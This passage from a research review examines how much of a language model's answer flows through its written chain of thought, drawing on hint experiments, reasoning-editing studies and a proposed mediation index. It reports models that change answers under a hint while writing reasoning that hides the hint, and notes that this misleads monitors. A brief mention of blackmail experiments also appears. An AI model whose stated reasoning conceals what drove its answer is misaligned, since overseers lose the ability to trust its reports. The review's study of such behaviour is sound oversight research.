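However, omitting the weak activations leaves another part of the model unaccounted for. On the same scaling curve as before, a 2.9% higher loss corresponds to about 60% of the original training compute. This comparison is rough because the curve comes from other, much smaller models, but it suggests that the weak activations matter for a complete account, even if they can be ignored when explaining many individual answers.

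Tigges and colleagues also came closer than most studies to measuring how much of a neuron's effect its validated name captures. They had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then asked a model to predict the neuron's activation word by word from the description alone. Inserting these predictions undid 73% of the restorable damage caused by switching off the neuron.

The 73% figure covers the ranges in which neurons are strongly active, and it is a percentage of the damage that could be repaired, not of the full damage. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 1.0 unit and at most 0.8 could be reversed, recovering 73% would reverse 0.58. The figure is therefore not the share of the model's output that names explain. The test also examines neurons separately, so it does not show what would happen if descriptions replaced the activations of thousands of neurons at once. Small mistakes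 might cancel or build up from layer to layer.

Neurons also cover only the feed-forward layers, so an explanation based on them has to account separately for attention heads and skip connections. Some neurons still have several unrelated roles. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

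In their safety experiments, selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The trained classifiers must have used information that the selected neurons missed. That information may lie in other neurons, and the model may not use it, so the gap in detection doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour bypasses its named concepts.

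## How much of a model's answer passes through its written reasoning?

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary words, before they answer. People who monitor these models often read the passage as an explanation of the answer. In mediation terms, the written reasoning is a readable mediator between the prompt and the answer, and any influence the prompt has on the answer that does not go through the words of that reasoning is a bypass.

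Written reasoning is harder to study than a concept layer. The model samples it word by word, so one prompt can produce many different passages and a single run may not be typical. Each word of the answer can also draw directly on the prompt, so a route around the reasoning is always available. Written reasoning also has no fixed list of variables to hold constant. A sentence like "she is too senior for this role" combines a judgement about the candidate with one about the job, and its wording may carry information beyond those two judgements.

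### Pairing a prompt with the wrong reasoning

Suppose the exposure is a hint added to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The output is the probability that the model answers B. To separate the routes, we let the model write its reasoning once without the hint and once with it, then pair each passage with each prompt and read off the probability of B. The results might be:

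| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The total effect is 0.80. The natural direct effect (NDE), the change when the hint appears but the reasoning stays as it was, is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The pure indirect effect (PIE), the change when the hint affects only the reasoning, is 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35. The remaining 0.25 is mediated interaction, so the reasoning's share of the total is 44% without the interaction and 75% with it.

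This procedure needs no access to activations, but it needs the full text of the reasoning and a way to insert it, which rules out many current commercial models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, which reran an older hint test on thirty models, notes that the newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested show only a summary of their reasoning.

### Reasoning that carries a hint without mentioning it

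The older test checks whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges using a hint. Anthropic compared it to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student mentions the note. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B on three sets of questions about science and general knowledge (OpenbookQA, ARC-Easy and StrategyQA), and later tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B on two of them. The hint was a professor's opinion, an answer inside a block of metadata, or black squares that marked the right option in four worked examples and the suggested option in the question. When a hint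 changed a small model's answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint in about 80% of cases or more.

One question was whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, Llama reasoned that mercury's high viscosity would stop the coin, and answered no. When the hint said a professor favoured yes, Llama argued for yes without mentioning the professor, writing that mercury has a very low viscosity and would carry the coin along.

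Zaman and Srivastava then measured both effects for reasoning that did not mention the hint. They call the PIE the natural indirect effect.

| Hint | Result for the probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|
| Professor | The PIE differed clearly from zero for all three small models on every dataset. It exceeded the NDE for Llama-3-8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The NDE was larger for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. |
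| Metadata | The NDE was generally larger. For Qwen-3-32B, the PIE was negative on both datasets. |
| Black squares | The PIE was generally larger. |

The reasoning also lowered the probability of the other options, and on this measure the PIE exceeded the NDE more often. The researchers conclude that reasoning can transmit a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. They suggest that metadata states the answer so plainly that the model needs little reasoning to reach it, while the squares are subtle enough to influence the answer through the reasoning.

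However, the hints are compared on different sets of questions. On OpenbookQA, the metadata changed 488 of Gemma's 500 answers and the black squares changed 27. The questions on which a faint hint succeeds may be ones where the model was unsure and its reasoning mattered more anyway. The two effects also can't be used to calculate the reasoning's share of the total effect, because the study does not report the interaction between them.

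Qwen-3-32B's negative PIE means that when the reasoning it wrote under the metadata hint was moved to the prompt without the hint, the hinted answer became less likely than it was with the model's original reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the reasoning of such models may suppress the hinted answer. If so, the reasoning and the bypass have opposite effects on the hinted answer, and a monitor who reads only the reasoning would mispredict the model's answer.

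A large PIE doesn't show that the model reached its answer by reasoning. The reasoning printed in the paper usually ends by stating an answer, and if the inserted text includes that line, the model can copy it. The PIE will then be large even if the model settled on B as soon as it read the hint and wrote the argument afterwards.

### Does the influence build up gradually?

Inserting only the first part of the reasoning avoids most of this problem, because the conclusion usually comes at the end. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's wrong hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a passage of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without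 the hint, followed by the first few sentences of that passage, and let it finish the reasoning 100 times.

The model usually chose the hinted answer gradually more often as the researchers inserted more sentences, and no single sentence was decisive. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post about the same experiments, gives an example in which the model chooses the hinted answer 10% of the time with no inserted text and 30% of the time after eight sentences. On this account, a hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to check a step. The word "Wait", which often marks such a check, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

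The size of the rise can't be used to estimate the average PIE, because Macar and colleagues selected passages that ended in the hinted answer. Suppose a model answers B 10% of the time without a hint and 30% with one, and the reasoning fully determines the answer. The average PIE is then 20 points. But inserting a complete passage that ended in B would raise the rate by 90 points, even if the model had written that passage without a hint. The post also compares word probabilities with and without the hint, which gives better evidence that the hint was responsible. The sentences that most increased the hinted answer tended to be those that the hint had made more likely.

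When a prompt contains a strong hint, the written reasoning may have little effect on the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes. They restarted the model 50 times from each step of its reasoning to see whether that step changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. At least one step did so in 58% of responses without a hint, but in only 15% of responses with one. The model followed the hint 95% of the time. In the example they print, the answer was almost certain before the reasoning began.

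This fits the metadata result but does not measure the direct effect. Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still leave the probability unchanged if the model would have written an equivalent step every time.

Macar and colleagues also applied mediation analysis to a bias with no explicit hint. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a Black woman or a white man. The presence or absence of certain kinds of sentences in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, averaged over eight résumés, and the mediation was statistically significant for five. The 77.5% figure comes from a regression on recorded responses, not from inserting text, so it depends on the assumption that there are no hidden common causes.

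### When the model can work from the prompt instead

Editing a model's written reasoning while keeping the prompt the same shows how much the model relies on that reasoning. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models produce a checklist, query or step-by-step trace that determines the answer by a fixed rule. They then changed an entry and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

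The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave very different results on two of the tasks. When it graded chemistry answers with a rubric, its score matched its own rubric entries 83% of the time and the edited entries equally often. When it predicted the output of a short program, its answer matched its own trace 74% of the time but the edited trace only 17%. A capable model can work out the program's output from the code in the prompt, whereas the rubric determines the grade. Agreement between reasoning and answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the reasoning.

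A model is sometimes right to ignore an edit, because some of the edits introduced errors that it could detect by rereading the code. Experiments that use edits can also underestimate the influence of the model's own words. In Macar and colleagues' experiments on blackmail and whistleblowing, handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had little effect, but sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects when the model itself had generated them at that point.

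### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked inside the network instead. They ran each model on a question with reasoning and on the same question without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the reasoning's word positions with activations from the run without reasoning. The "reasoning drop" is the resulting fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. For comparison, they patched equally many randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning and averaged the falls over several draws, which gives the "control drop". The index for that layer is

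CMI = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

Any negative drop counts as zero, and the index is zero if the two drops are tiny. A minimum value for the denominator keeps the ratio stable. With a reasoning drop of 0.6 and a control drop of 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

On StrategyQA questions, the index averaged over layers ranged from 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct to 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, trained specifically to reason, scored 0.082, while the much larger Phi-4 scored 0.0065. The researchers take this as a sign that training for reasoning matters more than size. They define "bypass" as 1 minus the index, which would give Qwen3-4B a complete bypass of 1.

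That reading is too strong, because the index is not a share of an effect. Drops of 0.006 and 0.002 also give 0.5, although the patch has lowered the answer's probability by less than 1%. If both drops are 0.6, the index is zero, although patching the reasoning has nearly halved the probability. The control is not neutral either, because its effect depends on which words are patched. These models process text from left to right, so if the question comes first, its activations are the same in both runs and patching them should change nothing. Patching the words just before the answer may have a large effect.

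Clipping at zero hides any case where the reasoning works against the answer, because a negative effect, like Qwen-3-32B's PIE, would look the same as no effect.

Averaging over layers can also overstate the bypass, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge. Once a model has copied what it needs from the reasoning to later positions, patching the original positions has no effect. Suppose a model depends entirely on its reasoning but finishes copying from it by layer 9 of 36. Even if its index were 1 in the first nine layers, it would be 0 in the other 27, so the average would be 0.25 and the "bypass" 75%.

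The test material also limits the results. The StrategyQA figures come from 20 prompts per model, and the reasoning in those prompts consists of facts and sub-questions supplied with the dataset, not text the model wrote. The near-total bypass reported on TruthfulQA, another dataset, means little because those prompts contain no reasoning after the phrase "Let's think step by step". The task also affects the scores more than the comparison between models suggests. DialoGPT-large averaged 0.014 on StrategyQA but 0.37 on 20 school maths problems, where its scores ranged from 0 to 0.868.

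### Why the two studies need not conflict

| | Hint study | CoT Mediation Index |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A hint appears in the prompt | Reasoning appears in the prompt |
| Who wrote the reasoning | The model | The dataset |
| What the researchers swap | The whole text | Activations at one layer |
| Output | Probability of the hinted answer | Log-probability of a reference answer, compared with a control patch |
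| Meaning of zero | Reasoning written under the hint favours the hinted answer no more than the original reasoning does | Patching the reasoning at that layer does no more damage than patching other words |

A model may be able to answer a factual question without the supplied facts, in which case they add nothing and its index is close to zero. The same model may still write a biased argument when the prompt contains a hint, and base its answer on that argument. Swapping the text changes the input to every layer, whereas patching one layer leaves the original words available to the layers below it.

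Qwen3-4B, the model with an index of zero, shows how much the method and task matter. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave it chains of invented facts to look up, so that it could not answer from memory, and it wrote down the result of each step. They then replaced the activations at one written step with those from a run in which that step had a different result, and checked whether the final answer changed to the one the different result implied.

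At layer 8 of 36, the answer changed as predicted for 76.9% of the steps, compared with about 11% for patches at random positions. The effect had disappeared by layer 20, which is consistent with the model having already extracted information from the text. The index was zero in the early layers too, so late layers can't fully explain that result. The different task, the supplied text and the control patches are more likely reasons.

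The ranking of models also changed. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.056 on the index, above Qwen3-4B's zero, but only 54.8% of its written steps changed the answer as predicted at its best middle layer. This share fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

Editing the words of a step instead of its activations changed Qwen3-4B's answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model depends on its reasoning. Activation editing could also understate it, because by layer 8 the activations of later words may already contain information from the original step. The text-editing figure is more relevant to a monitor who sees only the words. Neither figure necessarily holds for questions the model can answer without writing anything down.
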